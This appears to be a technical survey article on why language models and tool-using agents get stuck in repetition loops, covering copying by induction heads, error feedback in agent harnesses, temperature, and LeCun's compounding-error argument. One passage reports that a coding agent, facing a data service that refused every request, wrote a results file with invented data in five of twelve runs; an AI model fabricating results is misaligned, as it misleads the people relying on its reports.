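Pipis and colleagues cut the text at the first contradiction and had the teacher, QwQ-32B, continue it. All five greedy continuations corrected the mistake and reached the right answer. The researchers then sampled 50 continuations from each model at temperature 0.7, and GPT-5 judged that the teacher escaped the contradiction in all 50 and the student in 19. The student could therefore correct the mistake, but gave the correction too little probability.

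The final loop fits the theory less well. The paper treats it as another case of risk aversion, but writing "three" after listing three sets is easy. When the researchers cut the text there, all five of the teacher's greedy continuations looped too. The teacher had managed well from the earlier cut, so the failed attempts in between had probably made looping more likely. A loop can reinforce itself once it has begun, so it may continue for a different reason than it started.

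### What temperature repairs

The five-path graph shows why temperature has such a strong effect. Suppose the model has learned 0.30 for the jump back to the start and 0.14 for each path. The temperature formula turns these into the following probabilities:

| Temperature | Jump back to the start | Right path |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 90% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 48% | 10% |
| 1.0 | 30% | 14% |

At temperature 1 the model leaves the root on most visits, which makes long runs of jumps rare. But it still takes the right path only 14% of the time, compared with 70% in the training data. An extremely high temperature could raise this only to one in six, by making all six options equally likely.

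The experiments show the same limit. Pipis and colleagues trained a model on walks that sometimes tried wrong paths, so that it could learn to explore. At temperature 1 it reached the goal in 72% of cases, while a perfect learner would almost always have reached it, and it needed 67 tokens on average instead of 25. Temperature worked much better on the small, persistent errors, raising accuracy from 44% to about 99% with answers about as long as those in the training data. Temperature therefore helps less when the learning errors are larger.

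DeepSeek recommends a temperature between 0.5 and 0.7 for its R1 models, to prevent endless repetition and incoherent output. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* strongly recommends the default of 1.0 and warns that lower values may cause looping, particularly in complex mathematics. According to Vincent Schmalbach, a software developer, Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite ignore the setting.

A higher temperature may remove exact repetition without restoring progress. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, raised the temperature whenever GPT-2, a small model from 2019, began to loop. This cut the share of texts ending in a loop from 68% to 6%, but 94% of the texts were still unusually repetitive. Farid also tested a reasoning model with 0.6 billion parameters on 18 school mathematics problems, with a limit of 1,024 tokens. It finished 5 at temperature 0.2,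 11 at 0.6 and 4 at 1.0. At 0.2 it never looped word for word, but it kept rephrasing the same step until it ran out of tokens. Eighteen problems are too few to identify the best temperature.

In the tests by Duan and colleagues, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B repeated sentences in 61% of responses at temperature 0.1, 45% at 0.6 and 4% at 1.0. The researchers also widened the choice of tokens at each setting, so temperature may not explain the whole drop. Loops of digits were more persistent, and in Phi-4-reasoning they rose from 20% to 39% between the lowest and highest settings. Some of these may not be real loops. In one sample question, the model must give 700 decimal places of the square root of 99,980,001. The root is exactly 9,999, so the correct answer is 700 zeros. The study counts more than 500 tokens of repeated digits as a loop, so it could count this correct answer as one.

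### Whether some problem is always hard enough

Pipis and colleagues don't test their conjecture that some problems may always be hard enough to cause a loop. Every model will plausibly meet some step it can't identify, but a loop also requires an easy alternative that leads back to the same point. If 30% of the hard problems in the training data were followed by an admission of failure instead of a restatement, then by the same arithmetic a model unable to choose among three steps would admit failure. Whether a hard problem leads to a loop therefore depends partly on which easy alternative the training data contain.

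Pipis and colleagues found that the instruction-following versions of Qwen and Phi-4 looped very little, while the reasoning versions looped often. They suggest that reasoning transcripts contain more restating and backtracking, which gives a model more ways to return to an earlier point. However, the instruction-following versions also wrote shorter responses, so they had less room to loop.

The largest model they tested has 32 billion parameters, and both detailed examples come from one model with 1.5 billion. The main patterns also appeared on 198 graduate-level science questions, so they aren't limited to competition mathematics. The link between the graph task and real reasoning is weaker. The researchers can list every possible step in a graph and measure its probability, but in ordinary text one step can take countless forms and several causes may act at once. The graph results show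 that both mechanisms can start a loop in a transformer, but not how many real loops each one causes.

The graph task also lacks the outside messages that every agent receives. An agent that repeats a failed command, for example, usually gets an error message each time.

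## Why a loop continues after the agent is told it failed

When an agent's command fails, the harness usually adds both the command and the error message to the context. The model may then repeat the command, even though the error message indicates that it should try something else, because transformers are very good at copying text from their context.

### Attention heads that copy

Most layers of a transformer contain attention heads, each of which assigns weights to earlier tokens and passes on information from the tokens with the most weight. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) describes a kind of head, called an induction head, that continues patterns. If token A was followed by token B earlier in the context, an induction head makes B more likely when A appears again. For example, after "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it favours "sat".

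A model can continue a repeated pattern using two attention heads in different layers. The first records, at each position, which token came just before. The second, called an induction head, attends to a position whose recorded token matches the current one and raises the probability of the token at that position. If B followed A earlier in the text, the model becomes more likely to predict B when A appears again. This works for any pair of tokens, whether or not the text resembles the training data, so researchers can identify induction heads by running a model on repeated sequences of random tokens. An induction head can still predict the next call in a transcript of 200 identical failed calls, even if nothing in training resembled that transcript.

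Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers and disabled individual heads more than 50,000 times. Disabling induction heads in small models greatly reduced the benefit the model got from earlier context, but their evidence for large models is only correlational. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) found strong matching behaviour in about 3% of the 1,024 heads of Llama-3-8B. The copying itself is spread across more heads. Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, cite an earlier experiment in which copying ability fell almost steadily as researchers removed heads, beginning with those that copied least. Switching off a few heads is therefore unlikely to stop a model from copying, and it would also do harm, because an agent has to copy file names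 and tool arguments exactly.

### Each repeat makes the next one more likely

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, measured how repetition affects a 750-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia articles. They took 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 strings of random tokens, repeated each one 100 times, and recorded the probability the model gave each token. Over 90% of a sentence's tokens were more probable the second time it appeared than the first. The probabilities kept rising with further repeats until they levelled off. Random strings showed the same effect, so text doesn't have to make sense for repetition to make it more probable.

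The probability of a repeated sentence rose faster and further if the sentence was likely to begin with. Greedy decoding tends to produce such sentences, so a model is especially prone to repeating its own output. The model had almost no examples of this behaviour to learn from, since immediately repeated sentences made up only about 0.02% of the training text. Xu and colleagues suggest that the model learned copying as a shortcut, because names and set phrases recur in ordinary text, and then applied it to whole sentences.

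The rising probabilities also make it harder for random sampling to break a loop. If a model gives each token of a 20-token sentence a probability of 90%, it will repeat the whole sentence 12% of the time. That rises to 82% of the time at 99% per token, and to 98% of the time at 99.9% per token. A temperature high enough to break a loop after two rounds may therefore be too low after twenty.

Training can reduce the effect. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned the model on artificially repeated sentences and penalized it when it failed to lower a sentence's probability from one copy to the next. The model then repeated itself less, and its ordinary predictions got no worse. However, the model was small by current standards, and its context contained no indication that the repeated sentence was wrong.

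### Ideas repeat before words

To study how loops develop in reasoning models, Duan and colleagues had GPT-5 write 100 problems for each of seven tasks: square roots, long division, Newton's method, the Tower of Hanoi, truth-teller puzzles, path planning and logic puzzles about who knows what. They chose tasks that cause loops, so the loop rates are a poor guide to how often models loop in ordinary use. At temperature 0.6, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B looped on 56% of these problems but on 7% of a sample of graduate-level questions.

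Every type of model looped on digits, but it was mainly reasoning models that looped on sentences. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B repeated sentences in 37% of its responses, while Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an ordinary instruction-following model of the same size, never did. Commercial models rarely repeated sentences. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, both from 2025, each did so in about two of 700 responses with their reasoning mode on.

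The researchers tracked loops of sentences by averaging the model's internal activations over each sentence and grouping the averages into 200 clusters. Sentences with similar content tended to fall into the same cluster. In the examples they show, the model began cycling through the same clusters before it repeated any sentence word for word. Many of the recurring sentences expressed doubt, such as "Wait, let me think differently."

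A few examples can't show how often ideas repeat first, but the researchers also built a detector that provides broader evidence. They trained a classifier to distinguish activations inside a loop from those in normal reasoning. It gives each sentence $i$ a score $x_i$, and the detector keeps a running total of how far the scores exceed their normal level $r$:

$$S_i = \max(0,\; S_{i-1} + x_i - r)$$

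It takes a long run of high scores to set off the alarm, because a single high score soon fades from the total. Across eight models, the alarm came before word-for-word repetition in 64% to 76% of loops, and in those loops it came 37 to 51 sentences early on average. So something in the model had usually changed well before the text began to repeat.

The detector would be hard to use in practice because it wrongly flagged 24% to 34% of normal responses. For R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, it caught 74% of loops and flagged 24% of normal responses. If 5% of responses looped, it would raise about 37 correct alarms and 228 false ones per 1,000 responses.

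Duan and colleagues attribute the persistence of loops to a V-shaped pattern of attention. The two models they examined closely, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and Qwen3-8B, gave most of their attention to the first few tokens of the context, which attract attention whatever they contain, and to the latest 128 tokens. Once a loop has filled those latest tokens with repeated text, attention to that text grows and makes the same tokens more likely. When word-for-word repetition began, the model's uncertainty about the next token fell almost to zero, and its activations became nearly identical from one round to the next. Theorems on transformers predict this stability for some long, repetitive inputs.

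The V-shaped attention pattern can't cause a loop by itself, since it also appears in normal text, and the researchers didn't test whether altering it stops loops. Their intervention often worked, although they call loops nearly inescapable. When they inserted an instruction to conclude and give the answer after a passage had repeated three times, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B finished its reasoning within about 4,000 tokens in 80% of cases. This rose to 88% when they intervened at the first alarm. Both figures count finished reasoning, whether or not the answer was right.

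### When an error message makes repetition more likely

An error message also inserts outside text into the context. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, tested whether this makes small models less likely to repeat a failed call. Let $C$ be the context before the attempt, $a$ the failed call and $o$ the error message. The corrective gain is the change in the call's log-probability once the harness has recorded the failure:

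$$G = \log P(a \mid C) - \log P(a \mid C, a, o)$$

The gain is positive if the record makes the failed call less likely, and negative if it makes the call more likely.

The six models came from four families and had 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. They worked in a simulated office with twelve tools, such as a calendar and a contact list. Gumaan introduced mistakes into correct calls, such as writing "contact_name" where the tool expects "name", so that every model faced the same errors. The gain was negative for all six models, with an average of −17.38 in natural logarithms, or −1.03 per token. This is equivalent to multiplying the probability of each token by about 2.8. In a second test with faulty Python programs and real error messages, the three smallest models showed an effect of about the same size per token.

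Gumaan also compared four candidates for the next action: the failed call, the correct call and two other wrong calls. The failed call's share of their combined probability rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 afterwards. The later figure ranged from 0.25 for Llama-3.2-1B to 0.88 for the smallest model. These shares overstate how often an agent would repeat itself, because an agent can write something other than the four candidates. With greedy decoding, the models generated the exact failed call in 0% of cases before the attempt and 19% afterwards. Two of the six models never generated it.

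To find out why the record backfired, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral reply, $n$, which only acknowledged the call. This splits the effect into two terms:

$$-G = \underbrace{\log P(a \mid C, a, n) - \log P(a \mid C)}_{\text{copying}} + \underbrace{\log P(a \mid C, a, o) - \log P(a \mid C, a, n)}_{\text{meaning}}$$

The copying term measures the effect of having the call's wording in the context. The meaning term measures what changes when the reply reports that the call failed. For tool calls, copying averaged 14.50, or 83% of the total. The meaning term was 2.84, so the error message also made repetition slightly more likely, possibly because it named the tool and its argument again. With the Python programs, the error messages pushed the models away from the faulty code, but copying was far stronger.

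Copying also made the correct call more probable, because the correct call usually differs from the failed one by a single name or value. But the log-probability of the failed call rose by about 13 more than that of the correct call. Longer error messages with a hint about the right argument made no measurable difference. Messages that quoted the failed call made repetition more likely, and so did a second and third identical failure. The third failure added less than the second, similar to the levelling off that Xu and colleagues observed.

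### Changing what the harness records

If the wording of a failed call is the main reason the agent repeats it, the harness can leave the call out of the context. Gumaan replaced the call and its error message with a short description, such as a note that the contact search had failed because it didn't recognise an argument name. This removed 76% of the effect. A bare note that an attempt had failed worked at least as well, so the benefit came from leaving out the call. An instruction not to repeat failed calls had no measurable effect.

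These tests measured probabilities for calls that Gumaan had written. In a further experiment, Qwen2.5-0.5B chose its own actions on 24 tasks, with greedy decoding and at most six steps per task:

| What the harness did | Tasks solved | Failed actions that repeated an earlier failure | Runs ending in a loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept the call and the error message | 42% | 31% | 29% |
| Kept both and told the model not to repeat failed calls | 58% | 24% | 17% |
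| Described the failure without quoting the call | 33% | 16% | 8% |
| Deleted the failed step | 33% | 80% | 67% |
| Kept both but blocked the exact text of failed calls | 42% | 8% | 12% |
| Described the failure and blocked the text | 33% | 7% | 4% |

Deleting the failed step was by far the worst option. It restored the context that had produced the mistake, and a model using greedy decoding always gives the same output for the same context. A repeat rate of 80% is close to the maximum, because the first failure in a run can't be a repeat. Qwen3-8B likewise tended to repeat its latest tool call when compaction had removed that call from the history. With random sampling, deletion should do less harm, because the model may choose a different action next time.

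The table also shows that feedback does not always backfire. The models were unlikely to write the calls in the first test, so the probability of those calls had plenty of room to rise. In the second experiment, each failed call was already the model's first choice, and keeping the call and the error message led to far fewer repeats than deleting them (31% against 80%). An ordinary failure record may therefore reduce repetition of the model's own mistakes, although a description without the call seems to reduce it further.

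Reducing repetition didn't lead the model to solve more tasks. It solved two fewer with the description and the same number with the block. The instruction not to repeat calls helped it solve four more, but the instruction's effect on repetition was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. In one run, the model had to convert 88 kilometres to miles and save the result, and it made the same faulty call to save the file five times. When the block prevented it from repeating the exact text, it made the same faulty call with pieces of the error message added as an extra argument. About 18% of the model's actions were ordinary prose where the harness expected a tool call, and a better failure record can't fix that problem.

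### Tests on larger models

The copying term shrank as models grew. In the SmolLM2 family, it fell from 21.7 at 135 million parameters to 11.7 at 1.7 billion. A trend line through all six models reaches zero corrective gain at about 38 billion parameters. Leaving out one model at a time puts that point anywhere from 20 to 79 billion, and Gumaan advises against relying on the estimate.

Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, tested 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, mainly measuring whether each model took the right next action after a failed call. In their first study, they gave eight of the models 60 short conversations for each kind of error, using greedy decoding. After a permanent error, such as denied access, seven of the eight always stopped calling the tool, while Llama-3.1-8B stopped in only 2% of conversations. After a temporary error,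 the right action was to retry the same call, but those seven models retried in at most 42% of conversations. Most of the eight models were therefore more likely to give up too early than to repeat a hopeless call.

Whether the model stops seems to depend on where the failure notice appears. When the harness removed the failed call and put a failure notice in the user's original request, Llama-3.1-8B never stopped, even if the notice included an instruction to call no more tools. When the notice came in a new user message after the failed call, the model stopped in 59 of 60 conversations. Llama-3.3-70B stopped in 95% of cases with the ordinary record, in 2% when the harness moved the failure into the original request, and in 100% when it kept the failed call and added the same notice in a new message. A change that reduces repetition in one model can therefore cause it in another. Copying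 can't fully explain the effect of the notice's position, because the wording was the same in both places.

Most of these conversations tested the first decision after a failure, so they are weak evidence of how an agent behaves after ten failures. Woo and colleagues also ran a small test with a real coding agent, in which a data service refused every request. Qwen3-8B, which had always stopped in the short conversations, contacted the service an average of 7.7 times per run, and Qwen3-32B contacted it 3.8 times. In five of the twelve runs, the agent wrote a results file with invented data. When the harness added a message that a retry wouldn't help, both models made one request per run and reported the problem every time.

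The averages are rough because each model had only six runs, and the repeated requests may have come from different commands. Still, the results suggest that a model that responds well to one failure may not do so throughout a longer task. None of the 13 models is among the strongest of late 2026, so the tests don't show how the strongest models respond to a failed call. Copying a failed call is also narrower than self-conditioning, in which errors in the context lead to further errors of any kind. Researchers have found self-conditioning in larger models too.

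### A puzzle in which false reports helped

If unchanging feedback helps sustain a loop, changing the feedback might break it, even if the new feedback is wrong. Zenkri and Brock (2026), in *Probing an Embodied LLM*, found some evidence for this with a mechanical puzzle called a lockbox. The lockbox has four movable parts, each with two positions, and whether a part can move depends on the positions of the others. The agent doesn't know these rules and has 20 moves to shift one target part.

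In the first experiment, OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model from 2024, controlled a robot arm. It solved eight of ten trials whether it saw camera images or received an exact description of every part. It needed up to 11 moves to reach that success rate with images and up to 15 with the exact description, although it misread far more of the results from images. Ten trials per condition are too few to draw strong conclusions from the difference in moves.

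The researchers then simulated the puzzle with GPT-4o, an older model without a separate reasoning phase. With a set probability, the simulation reported the opposite of what the agent's move had done. They ran 30 trials at each of seven probabilities, from 0% to 60%. When every report was accurate, GPT-4o succeeded in 23% of trials. Its success rate peaked at about 66% when 40% of the reports were false, and declined at higher probabilities.

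The researchers counted an action loop whenever a sequence of at least three moves appeared twice in a trial. About 80% of trials with accurate reports contained one, and the rate was about 26% lower at the 40% noise level. Zenkri and Brock suggest that accurate reports can keep a loop going. A part that won't move leaves the puzzle unchanged, so the agent sees the same state again and has no new information to prompt a different move, whereas a false report changes the context.

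The link between loops and success is a correlation, and causation could partly run the other way, since a trial ends when the agent succeeds and leaves less time for repetition. Repeating a sequence of three moves can also be worthwhile in a puzzle where the result depends on the other parts. Better information can't explain why GPT-4o did better with false reports, since a report that is wrong 40% of the time reveals very little. A simple strategy modelled on human behaviour solved the puzzle every time with the exact description, so accurate reports were enough. False reports probably helped GPT-4o by making its moves more varied, as a higher temperature might.

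## The argument from compounding errors

The loops described so far come from particular models, most of them small, so better models might avoid them. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued in 2023 that any model that writes one token at a time will fail on long enough answers. The argument takes up one slide in LeCun (2023), from a talk at MIT, and it rests on four premises:

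1. Each new token has some probability $e$ of taking the text outside the set of correct answers.
2. This probability is the same for every token.
3. The errors are independent, so getting one token right doesn't change the chance of getting the next one right.
4. A text that has left the set of correct answers never returns to it.

The probability that an answer of $n$ tokens is correct is then

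$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n$$

With a per-token error rate of $e = 0.01$, a 100-token answer is correct 37% of the time and a 500-token answer 0.7% of the time. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, calculates that the chance of success halves about every 70 tokens when $e$ is 1%, and about every 700 when it is 0.1%. Pipis and colleagues let reasoning models write up to 30,000 tokens. To have an even chance of getting all 30,000 right, a model could average only one error per 43,000 tokens.

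Better training reduces $e$, but the chance of success still falls towards zero as answers get longer. LeCun wrote in a Twitter thread, reproduced on the Japanese page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, that "one simply cannot eliminate the problem entirely" by training. The slide describes the problem as not fixable "without a major redesign".

### Equal and independent errors

Neither the 2023 slide nor the version in LeCun (2024) mentions independence. LeCun (2025) adds it to the slide as an assumption. In an interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*), LeCun calls it "a very strong assumption".

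The compounding-error formula depends heavily on the assumption that errors are independent. Suppose a model misunderstands 1% of prompts and gets every token wrong on those, but makes no errors on the rest. Each token still has a 1% chance of being wrong, yet 99% of answers are correct at any length. If the model instead made exactly one error in every 100-token answer, the error rate would be the same, but no answer would be correct.

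Error rates also differ from token to token. In the original star-graph task, a model that picks one of five paths at random and then follows it correctly succeeds 20% of the time, whether the path has 5 nodes or 500, because the only hard choice is which path to take. Long agent tasks may still contain many hard choices, so LeCun's concern could apply to them even if the formula doesn't.

A restatement from October 2026 does without independence. Pakniyat (2026), in *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics...*, counts the claims in a model's output instead of its tokens. The assumption is that as long as every claim so far has been correct, the next one has at least a probability $\alpha$ of being wrong, whatever the model has written. Each further claim then multiplies the chance of a perfect record by at most $1-\alpha$, so

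$$P(\text{first } M \text{ claims all correct}) \le (1-\alpha)^M$$

The errors can be related in any way, but the risk must never drop below $\alpha$. The model that misunderstands 1% of prompts doesn't meet this condition, because it makes no errors once its first claim is correct. A risk that keeps falling toward zero doesn't meet it either. If the risk starts at 1% per claim and halves after every 100 claims, the chance of a perfect record never falls below about 13%. Pakniyat notes that the assumption doesn't follow from the architecture alone, and leaves measuring $\alpha$ for particular models to future work. A minimum risk seems plausible for agents that keep meeting new difficulties during a long task.

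Even then, the bound covers only a record with no mistakes. Pakniyat points out that the final answer can still be correct after a mistake, because a later claim can correct an earlier one.

### Recovering from an error

Whether a text can return to the set of correct answers depends partly on what the set contains. If it contains only texts without mistakes, $e$ may well be 1%, but an answer that makes a mistake and then corrects it can still be useful. If it contains every text that could still end in the right answer, a text that leaves it can't return, by definition, but $e$ is much smaller because a model can repair many of its mistakes. LeCun's argument works only if $e$ counts every mistake and every mistake is fatal.

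Miranda suggests comparing the formula with a model that has two states, on track and off track. Each token takes an on-track text off track with probability $e$ and brings an off-track text back with probability $r$. A text that starts on track is on track after $n$ tokens with probability

$$\frac{r}{e+r} + \frac{e}{e+r}(1-e-r)^n$$

With $e$ at 1%, even a small chance of recovery makes a large difference to long texts:

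| Chance of recovery per token | On track after 100 tokens | On track after 500 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (LeCun's premise) | 37% | 0.7% |
| 0.1% | 39% | 9% |
| 1% | 57% | 50% |
| 10% | 91% | 91% |

A checker, such as a program that verifies proofs, could raise $r$ by making the model go back and try again. Miranda proposes testing which formula better fits the success of real systems at different lengths, but reports no results. The chance of recovery varies between models. In the divisibility problem from the competition tests, QwQ-32B recovered from the contradiction far more often than its student.

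LeCun's fourth premise fits doom loops better than ordinary mistakes, because each repetition can make escape less likely. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of escaping in the first round of a loop, and the chance halves with every round. The agent then has a 29% chance of never escaping. The premise also fits irreversible actions. If each action carries a 0.1% risk of deleting the only copy of a file, an agent has a 37% chance of completing 1,000 actions without deleting it.

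### Corrections in the training data

Recovery also depends on whether the training data include examples of it. The forum post *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"*, written when GPT-4 was new, and its comments debate this point. The post quotes a commenter, Razied, who blames imitation rather than token-by-token generation. In Razied's example, a model analysing a chess game writes that the queen was captured when it is still on the board. Chess books don't contain that mistake, so the model has no examples of how to continue after it. It carries on as if the capture had happened, and its moves eventually stop making sense. Razied thought the remedy would be a collection of models' mistakes with human corrections, but that it would have to be many times larger than the internet and so would probably never exist.

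The post's author replied that the model would only need to correct small deviations before they grew. Another commenter pointed out that a model that reasons in writing can revise a wrong answer, so the chance of error can fall as the text gets longer.

A defender of the argument accepted this, but argued that long outputs must still drift away from human text. If $p$ is the distribution of human text, a typical model output of $n$ tokens is about $e^{-n\tau}$ times as probable under $p$ as a typical human text of the same length. The constant $\tau$ depends on how the model's distribution differs from $p$, and the defender took it to be always positive.

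It can be negative, because with the biased coin described earlier, a model that always wrote "heads" would produce sequences more probable than real ones. A falling probability also wouldn't show that the text was bad. If a model used "however" slightly more often than people do, its outputs would become exponentially less probable with length, even if every sentence were fine. The post's author replied similarly that what matters is whether each step makes sense given the text before it.

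Razied's premise was reasonable for models trained only on human text, although errata and forum threads contain some corrections. It describes current training less well. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts, which include the mistakes it tends to make. Distillation transcripts also contain corrections, but they correct the teacher's mistakes, which may differ from the student's.

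### Errors in imitation learning

The concern about compounding errors is older than large language models. A car that learns to steer by copying an expert may drift slightly towards the edge of the road. If the expert never drifted, the recordings don't show how to steer back. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, summarise the classic analysis, which Ross and Bagnell published in 2010. Let $H$ be the horizon, $R$ the largest possible total reward, and $L$ the share of steps on which the learner disagrees with the expert in situations from the expert's own runs. Up to a constant, the learner's loss of reward compared with the expert is at most

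$$R \cdot H \cdot L$$

If each step can earn one point, $R$ equals $H$ and the loss can grow with the square of the horizon. Suppose a learner makes an error on 0.1% of steps and earns nothing after its first error. It loses about 5 points on a task of 100 steps and about 19 on a task of 200. If it could recover after a single step, it would lose only 0.1 points on the shorter task and 0.2 on the longer one.

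Ross and colleagues published a remedy called DAgger in 2011. The learner attempts the task itself, and an expert labels each situation the learner reaches with the action the expert would have taken. The learner trains on these labels and tries again. In the driving example, the expert would supply the correct steering for a car that has already drifted. On-policy distillation works similarly, with a teacher model in place of the expert.

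After $n$ attempts, DAgger's loss is at most about

$$\mu H \cdot \frac{\log|\Pi|}{n}$$

Here $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the learner can choose from. The recoverability parameter $\mu$ is the largest loss that one wrong action can cause if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If $\mu$ stays small, the loss grows only in proportion to the horizon. A repeated tool call usually causes little loss, because an expert who took over could try something else. If an agent deletes the only backup, $\mu$ may be as large as $R$, and DAgger's bound is no better than Ross and Bagnell's.

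### When the model can match the expert

Foster and colleagues prove that ordinary next-token training can avoid the quadratic growth in error without help from an expert during training. Their main condition is that some setting of the model's parameters reproduces the expert exactly.

They compare the model and the expert over whole sequences, using the squared Hellinger distance:

$$D^2(P,Q) = \sum_x \left(\sqrt{P(x)} - \sqrt{Q(x)}\right)^2$$

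It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 2 if they have no sequence in common. If the expert always takes the same action in the same situation, the loss of reward is at most $4R$ times this distance. After training on $n$ recordings, the following bound holds with probability at least $1-\delta$:

$$\text{loss of reward} \le 8R \cdot \frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

The horizon doesn't appear in the bound. Suppose a completed task earns one point in total, the learner has a million policies to choose from, and $\delta$ is 5%. With 14,000 recordings, the loss is at most about 0.01 points, whether each recording has 100 steps or 10,000.

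The proof relies on the first disagreement between the learner and the expert. Until then they have taken the same actions, so the learner is still in situations that the recordings cover. Longer recordings also make a bad policy easier to detect. A policy with an independent 1% chance of error per step would depart from the expert at least once in about 99% of 500-step recordings, so training would favour a more accurate one. In LeCun's terms, $e$ can fall as the training sequences get longer. If $e$ equals $0.01/n$, then $(1-e)^n$ stays at about 99% at any length.

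The result requires the model to use the same parameters at every step, as transformers do, and to train on recordings as long as the task. It also assumes that training finds the best-fitting parameters. In the star-graph task, training did not find the backward method, even though a network might have been able to represent it. The bound is also unhelpful for large models, since by the same calculation a network with a billion 16-bit parameters would need about 90 billion recordings before the bound fell below one point. The theorem is therefore better evidence about how errors depend on length than about how large they are.

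Human text is also less predictable than this expert, since people continue the same passage in different ways. Foster and colleagues prove a similar result for random experts, but the loss then shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$. The bound still doesn't depend on the horizon if the total reward is fixed. If every step earns its own reward, the number of recordings needed can again grow with the square of the horizon.

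In one set of experiments, a simulated walking robot and a player of an Atari game did no worse relative to the expert as the task got longer. Simplified tests with text-generating transformers gave a similar but less clear result.

### When no setting of the parameters fits exactly

A real model probably can't reproduce the distribution of all human text, so it is misspecified. Pipis and colleagues' model that can't distinguish between several hard steps is a simple example. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, show that errors can then grow with length even with unlimited data. In some cases the best available parameters have a squared Hellinger distance of at most $\varepsilon^2$ from the target, but next-token training chooses parameters with a distance of at least about

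$$\min(1,\; \varepsilon^2 H)$$

If $\varepsilon^2$ is 0.0001, the trained model's distance can be around 0.01 for sequences of 100 tokens and around 1 for sequences of 10,000. The approximation factor, which is the ratio of the trained model's error to the best available error, is therefore of order $H$, the sequence length.

Changing the training objective has limited benefit. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that every objective that sums a separate loss for each token has a worst-case factor of at least order $H$. This includes the objectives of online methods such as DAgger, so expert labels alone don't remove the problem. An estimator that compares whole sequences can reduce the factor to a constant using the same kind of data, but it needs an impractical amount of computation. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can achieve a constant factor, even for a simple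 class of models with fixed features.

These results partly support LeCun. When $ne$ is small, $(1-e)^n$ also implies that the chance of failure grows in proportion to length. But LeCun's argument covers every model that writes token by token, whereas Rohatgi and colleagues show only that this growth happens in some cases. They also show that the training data contain enough information to avoid it.

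### A rare prompt that spoils a common one

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning*, a paper from November, give an example of how next-token training can make a poor choice. The model has one adjustable parameter, $\theta$, between 0 and 1, and writes sequences of $H$ zeros and ones. After a common prompt, the correct output is a series of fair coin tosses. After a rare prompt, which makes up one in $H$ of all prompts, it is a series of ones. With $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$, the model writes a one with probability

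$$\sigma(\theta/\sqrt{H}) \text{ after the common prompt}, \qquad \sigma(\theta) \text{ after the rare prompt}$$

When $H = 10{,}000$ and $\theta = 0$, the model tosses a fair coin after either prompt. It is perfect on the common prompt and fails on the rare one. Because the rare prompt comes up only once in 10,000 times, the squared Hellinger distance from the target is only about 0.0002.

Next-token training nevertheless yields $\theta = 1$, because the rare prompt adds 10,000 badly predicted tokens each time it appears. Moving $\theta$ from 0 to 1 reduces the rare prompt's contribution to the average loss from 0.69 to 0.31 and raises the common prompt's contribution by only about 0.13.

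The model now gets both prompts wrong. After the common prompt, it writes a one 50.25% of the time, or about 25 too many per sequence. This is a minor fault, well within the normal variation of a fair coin. After the rare prompt, it writes a one 73% of the time, so it still has practically no chance of writing 10,000 in a row. The squared distance has risen to about 0.06, roughly 300 times its value at $\theta = 0$. For longer sequences, the trained model's error stays near 0.06 even though the best available error approaches zero.

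Each token in the example depends only on the prompt, so this error doesn't come from the model conditioning on its own mistakes. The rare output is pure repetition, like some server logs. Training on such text might make a model slightly more repetitive elsewhere, but Jiang and colleagues don't study loops, and a large network can separate repetitive text from other text far better than a one-parameter model can.

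For a broader class of models, they give an efficient algorithm that reduces the factor from order $H$ to order $\sqrt{H}$, or from about 10,000 to about 100 for sequences of 10,000 tokens. When the model has many parameters, the algorithm gives less weight to a few exceptional training sequences that would otherwise pull the parameters away from a good fit. They also prove that no efficient algorithm can do better across all model sizes, unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false.

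Both results cover models that choose between two tokens using a weighted sum of fixed features, while transformers learn their own features. The algorithm must also return a model from the same class. It is still an open problem whether an efficient algorithm could do better by returning a different kind of model.

### Prompts from outside the training distribution

Foster, Rohatgi, Jiang and their colleagues assume that prompts in use come from the same distribution as prompts in training. Weaker versions of their guarantees hold when the same kinds of prompts appear in different proportions. If a model fails with probability $\delta$ in training conditions, and no situation is more than $B$ times as common in use as in training, the model fails in use with probability at most $B\delta$. For example, if failed tool calls go from 1% of cases to 30%, a failure rate of 0.1% could rise to 3%.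 If a situation occurs in use but never in training, no finite $B$ exists, and the theorems give no guarantee.

In the podcast interview, LeCun also makes an argument about such inputs that doesn't depend on the length of the answer. Developers can train a model on the questions that most people ask, perhaps 80% of the total, but the training prompts are a tiny fraction of all possible prompts. Someone can therefore break the model by finding a prompt unlike any it was trained on. LeCun's examples are adding a string of random characters and replacing a few words of an English question with words from another language.

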